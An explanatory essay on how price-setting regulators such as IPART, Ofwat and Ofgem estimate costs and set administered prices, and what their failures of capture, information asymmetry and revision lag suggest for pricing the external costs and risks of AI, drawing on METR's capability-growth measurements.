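# Price-setting regulators as a model for pricing the risks and costs of AI

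## How a public body sets a price, and three ways it can fail

In price regulation, a public authority rather than a market decides what a firm may charge. Governments use it mainly where customers have no rival supplier, as with water pipes and power lines, and sometimes where no ordinary market exists, as with radio frequencies or bank deposit insurance. A regulator, tribunal or agency with legal power to set or approve a price is a *pricing body*, and the resulting price is an *administered price*.

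Price-setting regulators could also price the costs of artificial intelligence (AI). Its growth imposes costs on people who neither build nor buy it, such as households that share a grid with data centres, writers whose work is used as training data, and anyone hurt when a system fails. Someone has to estimate those costs before anyone can charge for them. Regulators have done similar work in other industries for decades, with mixed results.

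### Charging for harm

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that a government could deal with harmful externalities by taxing the activities that cause them. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. A plainer name is a *corrective price*, meaning a tax, fee or premium equal to the harm an activity does to others.

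Suppose a paint factory's effluent spoils a fishery downstream. The factory can make up to five tonnes of paint a day. The first tonne earns it $90, the next $70, then $50, $30 and $10, because it sells first to the buyers who will pay the most. Each tonne costs the fishery $40 in lost catch. With no charge, the factory makes all five tonnes, since even the last one earns something. With a charge of $40 a tonne, it stops at three.

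| Charge per tonne | Tonnes made | Factory's earnings before the charge | Harm to the fishery | Earnings minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | $250 | $200 | $50 |
| $20 | 4 | $240 | $160 | $80 |
| $40 | 3 | $210 | $120 | $90 |
| $80 | 1 | $90 | $40 | $50 |

The charge works even if the fishery doesn't receive the money, because the gain comes from the factory making two fewer tonnes. Those two tonnes had earned the factory $40 and cost the fishery $80. Setting the charge too high or too low loses some of this gain. In this example, a charge of half the true harm still secures most of the gain, but a charge of twice the harm is no better than no charge.

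Every tonne here does the same harm. When harm per tonne rises with output, the right charge is the *marginal* harm, the damage done by the last tonne. A charge based on the average would be too low.

It also matters what the government measures. Suppose a filter costs $15 a tonne and removes three quarters of the effluent. If the charge falls on paint, the factory has no reason to buy one. If it falls on effluent, the filter cuts the charge from $40 a tonne to $10, so the factory fits it, makes four tonnes, and leaves $140 of earnings after the filter and the remaining harm, against $90 before. The measured quantity on which a price falls is its *charging base*, and a poor one can waste a well-estimated price. (A government could instead cap the effluent and let firms trade permits, an alternative that matters most for levies on computing power.)

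### What a pricing body has to estimate

The example assumed that everyone knew the $40 figure. Real pricing bodies have to estimate the figures they use, and they do not all estimate the same quantity.

Water and energy regulators mostly estimate what a well-run company would need to spend to provide the service, known as its efficient cost. State commissions in the United States do much the same when they set electricity tariffs. A price set this way protects customers from a monopoly. It need not correct any externality, although it can where one customer's arrival raises everyone else's bill.

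Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has a different task when it sets annual fees for mobile spectrum. The frequencies cost almost nothing to produce, so the fee depends on their value to the next-best user. If a block is worth $5 million a year to the operator that holds it and $3 million to its closest rival, a fee of $3 million charges the holder for the value its use denies to that rival. The US Copyright Royalty Board has a related task in setting music royalties, since it must judge what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed.

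Deposit insurers and insurance commissioners work with expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a $50 million loss gives an expected harm of $500,000 a year. Expected harm is the closest of the three to a corrective price. For rare disasters, the main difficulty is estimating the probability.

A single regulator can work across several industries. The New South Wales government established the Independent Pricing and Regulatory Tribunal (IPART) in 1992, and IPART's *Governing Legislation* lists Acts on water, gas, electricity, taxis and local councils among the sources of its powers. IPART sets water prices in Sydney and several other areas, public transport fares, and the "rate peg" that limits what councils collect from property owners. It also publishes a guide price for the solar power that households sell to the grid.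 The same economists, lawyers and engineers can therefore work on different industries, at least where the underlying question is about cost.

### The arithmetic of a price control

IPART and many similar bodies build a firm's allowed revenue from a few blocks. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) gives the usual sum in AER's *Overview of building block framework* (2017):

Allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + tax + (allowed rate of return × asset base)

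The asset base is the money that investors have spent on pipes, plants and wires and not yet recovered. Depreciation returns that money to them bit by bit, and the rate of return pays them for waiting and for bearing risk. For example, a water company might have an asset base of $1,000 million, depreciation of $50 million and operating costs of $100 million. With an allowed return of 4%, and ignoring tax, its revenue is 100 + 50 + 40, or $190 million. If it sells 100 million kilolitres, the average price is $1.90 per kilolitre. An allowed return of 5% would raise the price to $2.00.

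A change of one percentage point in the return therefore changes every bill by about 5%, which is why companies and regulators argue about it so much. In the AER's breakdown for electricity distributors in New South Wales, the return on capital made up 52.8% of revenue. The share is lower but still large in *Our Plan 2020-24*, a proposal from the South Australian utility SA Water. For water services in 2020–21, the company sought A$348.1 million as a return on assets, A$200.2 million for depreciation, A$320.5 million for operations and A$19.6 million for tax.

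IPART's *Hunter Water prices 2025-2030* (2025), for example, set maximum prices for a utility that serves more than 250,000 households and businesses north of Sydney. The tribunal allowed revenue of A$2,426 million over five years, on the principle that customers pay for what the company should spend, which may differ from what it does spend. The typical yearly bill rises from A$1,241 to A$1,326 in the first year and then by an average of 3.8% a year plus inflation. Hunter Water had asked for more. Most of the difference came from the rate of return, which the company proposed at 3.6% and IPART set at 3.3% using newer market data.

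IPART also had to decide how to split the revenue between fixed and usage charges. It estimated that supplying an extra kilolitre costs at least A$4.70, and allowed the usage charge to rise from A$2.89 to A$4.40 per kilolitre by 2029–30, before inflation. The increase brings the price of an extra kilolitre closer to the cost of supplying it, following the same marginal reasoning as in the paint factory.

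Between reviews, many regulators cap yearly price rises at inflation minus X, where X is the yearly productivity gain the regulator expects. The British government applied this formula to British Telecom in 1984, with an X of 3. If inflation is 4% and X is 3, the cap rises by 1% a year. A firm that starts with a price and a unit cost of $100 may then charge $105.10 after five years. If it does nothing to become more efficient, its unit cost grows with inflation to $121.67 and it loses money on every unit. If it cuts its real costs by 5% a year, its unit cost falls to $94.14 and it makes nearly $11 a unit. X can also be negative when a regulator expects heavy investment, as with the typical Hunter Water bill, which rises by 3.8% a year on top of inflation.

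### Capture

These calculations depend on judgements, which the regulated firms have strong reasons to try to influence. *Capture* means steering a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the firms it regulates. The Chicago economist George Stigler made the classic argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". His article made the idea famous, although the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

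In Stigler's account, a state can help an industry by paying it a subsidy, keeping out new rivals, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Firms usually want protection from rivals more than they want cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. A traveller who prefers the train to the plane can buy a ticket, but a voter has to judge hundreds of policies at once, through a representative, every few years, and gains almost nothing by studying any one of them. An industry with a fortune at stake in a single rule will pay for lobbyists, campaign help and persuasion, while its customers, who lose a few dollars each, will not. Political parties in a democracy grant these favours because they need votes and resources, and the industry can supply both.

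Stigler's evidence was uneven. State weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s fitted his theory fairly well, because they were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways ran mostly long hauls and so faced less competition from road transport. His figures on occupational licensing fitted less well. Only nine of 22 coefficients were statistically significant, and he called those results "not robust". An earlier study by Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that electricity regulation had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. That finding does not show whether the regulators were captured or merely ineffective.

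Critics have mostly attacked Stigler's phrase "as a rule". An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses in his article. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later made a milder claim, that a rule can do good on balance and still favour incumbents because large firms can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily. His examples are US drug approval and the bank rules of 2010. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his argument.

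The more substantial reply is that other groups organise too, and regulators also face pressure from consumer advocates, large industrial customers and courts. Stigler's own framework allows for this. He expected a small occupation to have trouble getting a licensing law if all its members worked for a few employers, because those employers would fight it. He also noted that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets. On that reasoning, the danger of capture is greatest where the people who pay are many, scattered and unaware that they are paying.

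IPART's review of Hunter Water gives some idea of how much counter-pressure exists in practice. An ombudsman and the Justice and Equity Centre, an advocacy group, took part. IPART received 38 submissions on its first paper and 20 on its draft, and 45 people came to a public hearing. Anyone unhappy with a decision can also challenge the tribunal in legal proceedings. The typical bill in the final year was A$97 lower than the company had proposed. But IPART accepted about A$460 million for a desalination plant even though its own consultants had advised that the company could defer it. The tribunal reasoned that the plant would also help when fires or floods spoil the water in the dams. A single decision like this proves little either way.

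Consumer groups can also struggle to take part even when they are invited. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre told IPART in *Regulating prices for consumers, with consumers* that these groups often lack the money and technical expertise that its reviews demand. An independent review of the tribunal's practices had also found considerable barriers. A fair test for capture therefore has to consider whether prices stayed above cost for years, whether the rules kept rivals out, and whether anyone with skill and money argued the other side, not just whether there was a formal right to be heard.

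### Information asymmetry

An honest regulator can still set a bad price if the firm knows its own costs, risks or efforts better than the regulator does, a problem called *information asymmetry*. Asking the firm does not help, since every firm would like to report high costs. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the best available response, which is for the regulator to offer a menu of contracts designed so that the firm's choice reveals its costs.

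Suppose a regulator wants up to 100 units of a service. Customers value the first 50 units at $20 each and the next 50 at $12. Only one firm can supply them, and each unit costs it either $6 or $10. The firm knows which, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely.

If the regulator plays safe and pays $10 a unit for all 100, a low-cost firm pockets $400. Customers get a service worth $1,600 for $1,000, so they are $600 ahead. Now let the regulator offer a choice instead:

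- a large contract, 100 units for $800
- a small contract, 50 units for $500

A high-cost firm would lose $200 on the large contract and break even on the small one, so it takes the small one. A low-cost firm makes $200 on either, so one extra dollar on the large contract is enough to make it choose that one. The regulator can therefore tell a firm's costs from its choice. But it cannot pay much less than $800 for the large contract, because a low-cost firm would then make more by posing as a high-cost one. The regulator has to let a low-cost firm keep the $200 profit in order to learn its costs.

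Customers come out $800 ahead if the firm turns out to be low-cost and $500 ahead if it does not, an average of $650. The average beats $600 only if the chance of a low-cost firm is above one in three. There is also waste, because a high-cost firm leaves unmade 50 units that customers value at $12 each and that would cost $10 each to make. The regulator could reduce the low-cost firm's profit further by shrinking the small contract, but then the customers of a high-cost firm would get even less.

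Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole brought this closer to real regulation in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). A regulator can normally read a firm's accounts afterwards, but it cannot tell whether a low cost reflects good luck or hard work. In their menu of contracts, a low-cost firm picks a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, while a high-cost firm picks a contract that reimburses part of its costs, which gives it less reason to economise. The regulator must still let the low-cost firm keep some profit, or that firm would pretend to have high costs.

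Few regulators use menus in this pure form, but the idea of paying companies for candour has spread. IPART grades companies' pricing proposals, and it awarded Hunter Water an allowance of 1.25% of its annual revenue requirement for a proposal rated "Advanced". It also compares companies with one another. In workshop slides, IPART (2018) described statistical comparisons across firms, productivity trends over time and item-by-item reviews of cost centres, and warned that benchmarking needs caution.

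Both tools have limits that will matter for AI. Comparison requires several similar firms, and a menu of contracts requires a regulator who knows at least the range of possible costs and roughly how likely each is. A menu can also draw out only what the firm already knows, so if a developer has no idea how likely its system is to cause a large accident, no choice of contracts will reveal the figure. The test of a regulator's estimates is therefore how far they missed what later came to light, and whether anybody could have known better at the time.

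### Revision lag

*Revision lag* is the time between a change in the facts behind a price and the date a corrected price takes effect. Some of this lag is due to slow procedures. Stigler cited work by Robert Gerwig, who found that natural gas sold across US state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal price reviews, including the cost of delay.

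But regulators also create lag on purpose. Suppose a water company could spend $30 million on better pumps and save $10 million a year. If the regulator lowered prices as soon as costs fell, the company would keep none of the savings, so it would not buy the pumps. If prices stay fixed for five years, the company keeps the $50 million it saves, and customers benefit from the lower cost after that. The number of years for which a regulator sets prices in advance is called a *control period*. Hunter Water's *IPART and pricing proposals* describes control periods of three to five years, with adjustments for inflation in between.

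A fixed period can give a company a reason to delay savings. The same pumps installed in the fourth year would earn the company only two years of savings, $20 million, so it would wait for the next period to begin. This is one reason for extra incentive schemes, such as the one for running costs that IPART proposed in *Delivering customer value* (2022). These schemes usually let a firm keep a saving for the same number of years, regardless of when in the period it makes the saving.

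Long control periods also leave prices exposed to events that managers cannot control. Regulators have two common remedies. A *re-opener* is a rule that lets a price change before the control period ends. A *true-up* is a later payment or refund that corrects a provisional or mistaken price. Using either one freely brings back the original problem, because a firm will not look for savings if it expects the regulator to take them back.

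This defence of delay applies to prices based on the firm's own costs, but it is much weaker for a corrective price. A paint factory that fits a filter pays less from that day on because it discharges less. If biologists find that the damage per litre has doubled, there is no efficiency reason to wait five years before doubling the rate. Frequent changes do make investment harder to plan, since a factory may hesitate to buy a ten-year filter if the charge could halve next spring. That is a reason to give notice and revise the rate by a known method, but probably not to freeze it for a long time.

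### A yardstick for the pace of AI

Whether a lag is tolerable depends on how fast the facts change. The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that tests AI models. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time of AI "time horizons" at about 3.6 months. When METR introduced the measure, it found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025).

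A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate the human time for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, and models usually finish tasks of that length much faster than people do.

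Estimates of how fast AI time horizons double are more reliable than the estimate for any single model. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

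At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Over a five-year control period, the same rate would give nearly 17 doublings, a factor of around 100,000. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, but it suggests that little of what a regulator knew about AI at the start of the period would still hold by the end.

METR's time horizons do not measure risk. The tasks are self-contained and have clear pass marks, and in METR's follow-up work the horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate. It is even less reason to expect harm to double, since harm depends on where people use the models, what safeguards are in place and who is exposed when the models fail. A pricing body could use the doubling time to judge how quickly its evidence goes out of date, but to set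 the price it would need other data, such as metered electricity, licensing deals or insurance claims.

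## Water and energy bills in Britain

Two British regulators limit what households pay for water and energy. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, sets its limits for five years at a time. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, now resets its cap on household gas and electricity tariffs every three months. The intervals differ mostly because Ofwat has to judge what it should cost to run and rebuild a regional monopoly, while Ofgem can use market prices for the largest item in an energy bill.

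### The 2024 water review, step by step

In its 2024 review, Ofwat set revenue limits for 16 privately owned companies from April 2025 to March 2030, using much the same building blocks as IPART. A full review takes about four years. The last stage begins when each company submits a business plan with its proposed spending, service improvements and bills. Ofwat's *Our final determinations for the 2024 price review* (2025) explains that each plan must also fit a 25-year strategy. In October 2023 the companies asked to spend a total of about £105 billion, compared with the £62 billion allowed in the previous five-year settlement.

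Ofwat then compared the companies with one another. It separates *base* costs, the routine spending that keeps a service running, from *enhancement* costs, the spending on improvements such as a new reservoir or fewer sewage spills. It uses statistical models to estimate what each company's base costs should be, given its size, the complexity of its treatment works and the layout of its network.

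Suppose the models predict costs of £100 million a year for one company. Ofwat expects every company to match the efficiency of the upper-quartile company, the one three quarters of the way up the ranking from least to most efficient. If the upper-quartile company spends 5% less than the models predict for it, the first company's allowance falls to £95 million. In 2024 Ofwat also expected even the best companies to become 1% more efficient each year, which would cut the allowance to about £90 million after five years.

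The models start from companies' past spending, so a company gains little by forecasting high routine costs. Enhancement costs are harder to estimate because projects such as new reservoirs have few precedents. Ofwat had benchmarks for about three quarters of this spending and gave equal weight to past costs and company forecasts. It examined the remaining schemes individually.

Ofwat's draft decisions in July 2024 allowed £88 billion, £16 billion less than the companies' plans, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Ofwat publishes PR24 draft determinations*. The companies then raised their request to about £112 billion. In December 2024 Ofwat allowed up to £104 billion, attributing the increase over the draft to new requirements and better evidence. Nearly 90% of the investment was for meeting legal requirements, so much of the increase followed from duties that Parliament and the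 environmental regulators had already imposed.

Ofwat's final decision looks stricter when compared with the companies' latest requests than with their original plans. In Water Magazine's *Ofwat approves £104bn upgrade for the water sector* (2024), the regulator said it had removed £8 billion of unjustified costs and saved customers another £2.8 billion through its approach to the rate of return. The allowance was 7% below the latest requests. It was only 1% below the original plans, according to Ofwat's *PR24 redeterminations*, written for the appeals that followed. Average bills were to rise by £157, or 36%, over the five years.

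A company that rejects its settlement can ask the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, to decide the matter again. Ten companies accepted. Five went to the CMA, and Thames Water, the largest company, also rejected its settlement but agreed with Ofwat to defer its case indefinitely. The five asked for £2.7 billion more than the £26.6 billion Ofwat had allowed them. The figures below come from the CMA's *PR24 Final determinations summary* (2026).

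| Company | Ofwat's decision (£m) | Extra sought (£m) | Change on appeal (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglian | 9,634 | 918 | +150 |
| Northumbrian | 5,205 | 290 | −9 |
| South East | 1,679 | 282 | +62 |
| Southern | 6,466 | 949 | +155 |
| Wessex | 3,632 | 243 | +106 |

(The last column measures the change from Ofwat's figures after some small updates that it had made in the meantime.)

The CMA's panel granted an increase of £463 million, 17% of what the companies wanted. More than half of it came from raising the allowed rate of return from 4.03% to 4.20%, mainly because interest rates had risen since Ofwat's decision. The panel cut routine spending by £32 million, added £289 million for improvements, and lowered the yearly efficiency target from 1% to 0.7%. It could reopen any part of a settlement, including parts a company did not want changed, and Northumbrian ended up slightly worse off.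 Southern's average bill over the period came to £641, compared with £420 in 2024–25. The company had sought £710.

The appeal therefore changed the five companies' revenue by less than 2%. The small change offers some reassurance about Ofwat's arithmetic, although the panel worked under the same law and used many of the same methods. The CMA's *Final decision on disputed price controls for 5 water companies* notes that the panel had at most 12 months for its work, while Ofwat had four years. The decision came on 10 March 2026, eleven months after the new prices took effect.

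A forecast that a company wrote in 2023 can thus affect bills until March 2030. Ofwat has ways to limit this effect. Companies can apply for money for some large schemes once the costs become clearer, and the CMA moved six more schemes into such processes. In 2026 Ofwat consulted on changing cost allowances partway through the period, in *Cost Change Draft Determinations 2026*. It also makes true-ups, which correct for the gap between forecast and actual performance. It published those for 2024–25 in December 2025, as reported in Wired-Gov's *Ofwat publishes final determinations for blind-year adjustment 2024-25* (2025). Some of these corrections will affect bills only from April 2030, five years after that year ended.

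### What Ofwat did not know

Ofwat describes its statistical models, in *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023), as a way to reduce the information asymmetry between itself and the companies. It also considers itself unusually fortunate among economic regulators in having 16 companies to compare. (Only a handful of firms develop the most advanced AI models, so a regulator there would have far fewer.)

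However, comparing companies also shows them what the regulator will accept. By Ofwat's account, Anglian Water's first plan for improvements looked efficient against a range of Ofwat's benchmarks. After the draft decisions, Anglian raised its request substantially, often to match those benchmarks. Ofwat eventually allowed about £800 million, or 20%, more for improvements than Anglian first requested. When a firm chooses from a menu of contracts, its choice reveals its costs, but here Ofwat revealed what it would accept before Anglian revised its request. Ofwat wrote this account while defending itself against Anglian's appeal, so it is hardly neutral, and some of Anglian's costs may really have risen.

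The evidence companies submit is also selective. Ofwat assumes that they report costs that have risen but not costs that have fallen, and that they point out errors in its calculations only when those errors hurt them. The five appellants raised around a hundred issues about costs.

The best-known estimate of what customers lost through a mistaken price concerns an earlier review, in 2009, when Ofwat fixed allowances for the companies' borrowing costs and taxes for 2010 to 2015. Interest rates and corporation tax were then lower than forecast. In *The economic regulation of the water sector* (2015), the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, estimated that the companies gained about £840 million from interest rates and £410 million from tax. They returned up to £435 million of this by absorbing other costs and discounting bills, which left a net windfall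 of at least £800 million.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was harsher than the NAO. It put the windfall at £1.2 billion, close to the NAO's figure before the deductions, and accused Ofwat of having "consistently over-estimated" the companies' financing and tax costs (WaterWorld, *Water utility bills £1.2bn too expensive in England and Wales*, 2016).

Ofwat replied that it had set those prices just after a severe financial crash and had locked in financing costs to shield customers from further turbulence. Water UK, the industry's trade body, added that companies also carry the risk of costs rising. Both points have some merit, because the same fixed allowance would have protected customers if interest rates had risen.

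The episode is a poor example of information asymmetry. The companies knew their own loans better than Ofwat did, but they had no private knowledge of where interest rates would go. Ofwat's mistake was to guess rates five years ahead when anyone could look them up later. In *Investigating the potential impacts of cost of debt indexation* (2015), the NAO modelled an alternative in which the allowance follows the rate at which similar companies can borrow. Ofwat has since adopted a version of this for new borrowing, which removes the need for a forecast without weakening a company's incentive to run its pipes efficiently.

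The condition of the pipes is a harder problem. Companies were replacing 0.14% of their water mains a year, a rate at which replacing the whole network would take 700 years, according to the NAO's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025). The average since privatisation in 1989 had been 0.83%. Comparing companies does not reveal a failing that they all share. If every company neglects its mains, low spending looks normal in the models, and the company that neglects them most may look the most efficient.

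Ofwat collected data on the condition of about 70% of the network during the 2024 review. It found no systematic problem, though it accepted that it had not covered every kind of asset, and it funded companies to replace mains three times as fast. The CMA still found a lack of robust evidence about the state of the assets and the investment they need. Ofwat did not know these things, and the companies probably did not either. The same could happen with AI. A regulator that compared developers' safety spending would learn who spends least, but not whether even the highest spender does enough.

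### Capture, or pressure for low bills

Staff move between Ofwat and the companies it regulates, which raises the worry that officials who hope for a later job in the industry may go easy on it. Cathryn Ross, who was Ofwat's chief executive when it answered the NAO in 2015, joined Thames Water in 2021 after a period at BT, and became its joint interim chief executive in 2023. Such a move does not show that anyone favoured a company while in office. A regulator also needs people who understand water companies, and few of them work anywhere else. In *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (November 2026), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee called for restrictions on recruitment between the companies and any new regulator.

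Thames Water's finances are the other main example. The government privatised the company without debt. Between 2006 and 2017, under owners led by the Australian bank Macquarie, its borrowing roughly tripled to more than £10 billion, while it paid out more than £2 billion in dividends. By 30 September 2026 its debt had reached £19.81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). Ofwat fined the company £122.7 million in May 2025, including £18.2 million for paying dividends that its performance did not justify.

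Ofwat argues that customers did not pay for this borrowing. It sets the rate of return for a hypothetical company with a moderate level of debt, so an owner who borrows more takes on the extra risk and reward. The price formula does work this way, but Ofwat's argument doesn't cover what happens when a company can't manage its debts. A company that supplies 16 million people cannot simply close, and if it runs out of money, it can't mend its pipes and will struggle to pay its fines.

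This now gives Thames's creditors considerable bargaining power. The latest offer from a group of them, London & Valley Water, includes £3.5 billion of new equity and would write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the most senior debt. It would also give the government a "golden share" with a veto over matters such as control of the company (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). In September, the chair of the EFRA Committee had urged ministers to refuse offers that came "in return for relief from fines" (*Reject Thames Water investors*, 2026). Thames's board recommended the new offer to Ofwat, which had not decided by 2 December (Wraight, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, 2026).

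This record does not quite fit Stigler's account, in which an industry acquires regulation to earn more than it otherwise could. The windfall of 2010–15 gives that account some support. But Ofwat reports that the average water bill was 6% lower in real terms in 2024–25 than in 2019–20, and a captured regulator would not normally let its industry's prices fall behind inflation. It would also be unlikely to reject so much of what companies ask for, or to have the CMA reject most of the rest.

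Another explanation is that ministers and regulators wanted low bills and accepted low investment in return. Voters notice a higher bill at once, but an old main left in place may not burst for decades. Ministers have said that they want bills to stay down. In December 2024 the environment department, Defra, said in *Coverage following Ofwat's final determinations on water bills* (2024) that bills "must remain affordable". In 2026 the Environment Secretary went further and told companies to offer better value at the next price review. In *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds* (2026), Defra called this step unprecedented.

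Statements like these show what ministers want, which is weaker evidence than a record of Ofwat giving way. Some of the fall in real bills also came from a few companies holding back charges during the pandemic and the rise in living costs that followed. Pressure for low bills and capture could both have played a part, since a company whose prices are too low to maintain its network can still pay large dividends if its owners borrow to fund them and the regulator does not stop them. Pressure for low bills seems to explain prices better than capture does. Capture more plausibly explains the years of light supervision of debt and dividends, though weak legal powers could also account for much of that. Ofwat did not write a firmer link between dividends and performance into company licences until 2023.

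### The plan to replace Ofwat

In 2024 the government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead an Independent Water Commission. Its final report, published in July 2025, made 88 recommendations and called for a fundamental "reset" of the sector. The Commission gave weight to the argument about low bills, and thought Ofwat relied too heavily on statistical models and knew too little about individual companies. It proposed a single regulator to replace Ofwat and take over the regulation of drinking water and of the industry's effect on the environment. The new regulator would supervise companies much as bank regulators do, with staff who each follow one company closely over time.

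The government accepted many of these recommendations in a white paper in January 2026 and said it would abolish Ofwat. Supervisory teams who know a particular company would oversee it and decide its funding. They should learn things that no model of 16 companies could show, such as which treatment works is about to fail. But they would also work closely with the people they regulate, which increases the risk of capture. The EFRA Committee, in *Reforming the water sector* (2026), gave the new regulator only tentative support and was "particularly concerned" about capture. The government has in effect accepted a greater risk of capture to get better information, and other pricing bodies that want better information may have to do the same.

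Abolishing Ofwat needs an Act of Parliament, and ministers have not yet introduced a bill. The water minister, Emma Hardy, told the Commons on 10 November 2026 that it would come "next year" (*Regional water councils*). On 2 December the opposition Liberal Democrats complained that ministers had promised it for 2026 (*DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*). The EFRA Committee wants the new framework in place by 2030. Until the law changes, Ofwat remains responsible for the 2025–30 prices, and the next review is due in 2029. Replacing Ofwat is therefore likely to take about as long as one of its five-year control periods.

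### An energy cap that follows the market

Ofgem's cap has a narrower purpose. Energy suppliers buy gas and electricity, pay the companies that own the pipes and wires to deliver it, and bill households. Households can switch supplier, but many never do, and suppliers used to charge these loyal customers more. Parliament responded with an Act in 2018, and since January 2019 Ofgem has capped the tariffs of households that have not chosen a fixed deal. The cap limits the price of each unit of energy and the daily standing charge. The yearly figure that newspapers quote is what a household with typical use would pay.

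Ofgem builds the cap by adding up the costs of supplying that household:

Cap = wholesale energy + networks + government schemes + supplier running costs + profit and a small margin for uncertainty + VAT

The wholesale part changes most. Traders publish daily prices for *forward contracts*, which are agreements to deliver gas or power in a later month or season. Under the original rule, Ofgem took contracts covering the following year and averaged their prices over six months, ending about two months before the new cap began. For a cap that started on 1 October, it averaged the prices from February to July.

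Suppliers could also work out from the rule how to protect themselves. A supplier that bought a small part of next winter's energy on each trading day from February to July would pay roughly the average price that Ofgem was going to allow. Later changes in the market price would then not matter to it, as long as it had bought for the right number of customers.

The cap's weakness was that it followed wholesale prices with a delay. Suppose the forward price has been £50 per megawatt-hour for a long time, jumps to £100 on 1 August, and stays there. The table shows the wholesale price included in the cap under the original rule and under the rule that replaced it in October 2022, which averages prices over a three-month window ending about six weeks before the cap begins.

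| Cap in force from | Six-monthly rule | Quarterly rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | £50 | about £58 |
| 1 January | £50 | £100 |
| 1 April | £100 | £100 |

Under the six-monthly rule, the cap takes eight months to reflect the new price. Under the quarterly rule, it reflects part of the increase after two months and all of it after five.

### The failures of 2021 and 2022

Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2021, when wholesale gas prices rose several-fold. The cap that took effect on 1 October, at £1,277 for a typical household, was based on prices from February to July and stayed in force until the end of March. Suppliers that had not bought energy in advance had to pay the market price and resell at a loss. Even careful suppliers had not bought energy for the households that moved onto the capped tariff when their cheap fixed deals ran out.

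In about a year from July 2021, 29 energy suppliers serving around four million households failed. Ofgem appointed other suppliers to take over the 2.4 million customers of 28 of them. In 2022 the National Audit Office put the cost of these transfers at £2.7 billion, or about £94 per household. All customers paid this through their bills, including those who had never used a failed supplier. The other company, Bulb, had about 1.6 million customers, too many for another supplier to take on at short notice, so the government kept it running with public money.

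The lag in the cap was only part of the cause, since larger suppliers that had bought energy in advance faced the same cap and mostly survived. The audit office also blamed Ofgem for letting firms enter the market and grow with little capital. Such a firm could avoid the cost of buying in advance, undercut its rivals while prices were low, and leave others to pay when prices rose. Similarly, Thames Water's owners kept the gains from running the company with little capital, while customers or taxpayers bore the risk of losses. Even a frequently revised price cap seems to need capital rules alongside it.

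In August 2022, during the energy crisis, Ofgem announced that it would update the price cap every three months instead of every six, starting in October. It also shortened the notice that suppliers and households get of a new price from two months to 25 working days. The cap rose from £1,971 in April 2022 to £3,549 in October and £4,279 the following January, but households did not pay the last two amounts because a government subsidy held the typical bill at £2,500. The cap then fell to £3,280 in April 2023 and £2,074 in July. Under the old timetable, households would have waited until October for the July cut.

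Faster revision also makes budgeting harder for customers, because the price can change four times a year, including in the middle of winter. A formula doesn't end lobbying either, because companies can lobby the people who write it. In August 2022 Christine Farnish, a member of Ofgem's board, resigned over a related decision to let suppliers recover some of their wholesale costs sooner. She thought the regulator had not struck the right balance between suppliers and consumers. Ofgem replied that more supplier failures would have cost customers more, which is at least plausible after a year in which 29 suppliers had failed.

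### Why Ofgem could move faster

Ofgem can recalculate the cap in weeks because its main input is a published market price. It does not need to ask suppliers what energy costs, so a supplier gains nothing by exaggerating, and a small supplier cannot shift the market price. Ofgem occasionally proposes to change the formula, which leads to arguments about method, but otherwise the work is mostly arithmetic. Anyone with the same data can check the result, and analysts regularly forecast the new cap quite closely before Ofgem announces it.

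The regulator also has less reason to keep the price fixed, because suppliers cannot lower the world price of gas by working harder. A pricing body for AI could treat a data centre's electricity costs similarly, since meters measure the electricity used and markets set its price. But it would have no market price to copy for the chance that an AI system causes an accident.

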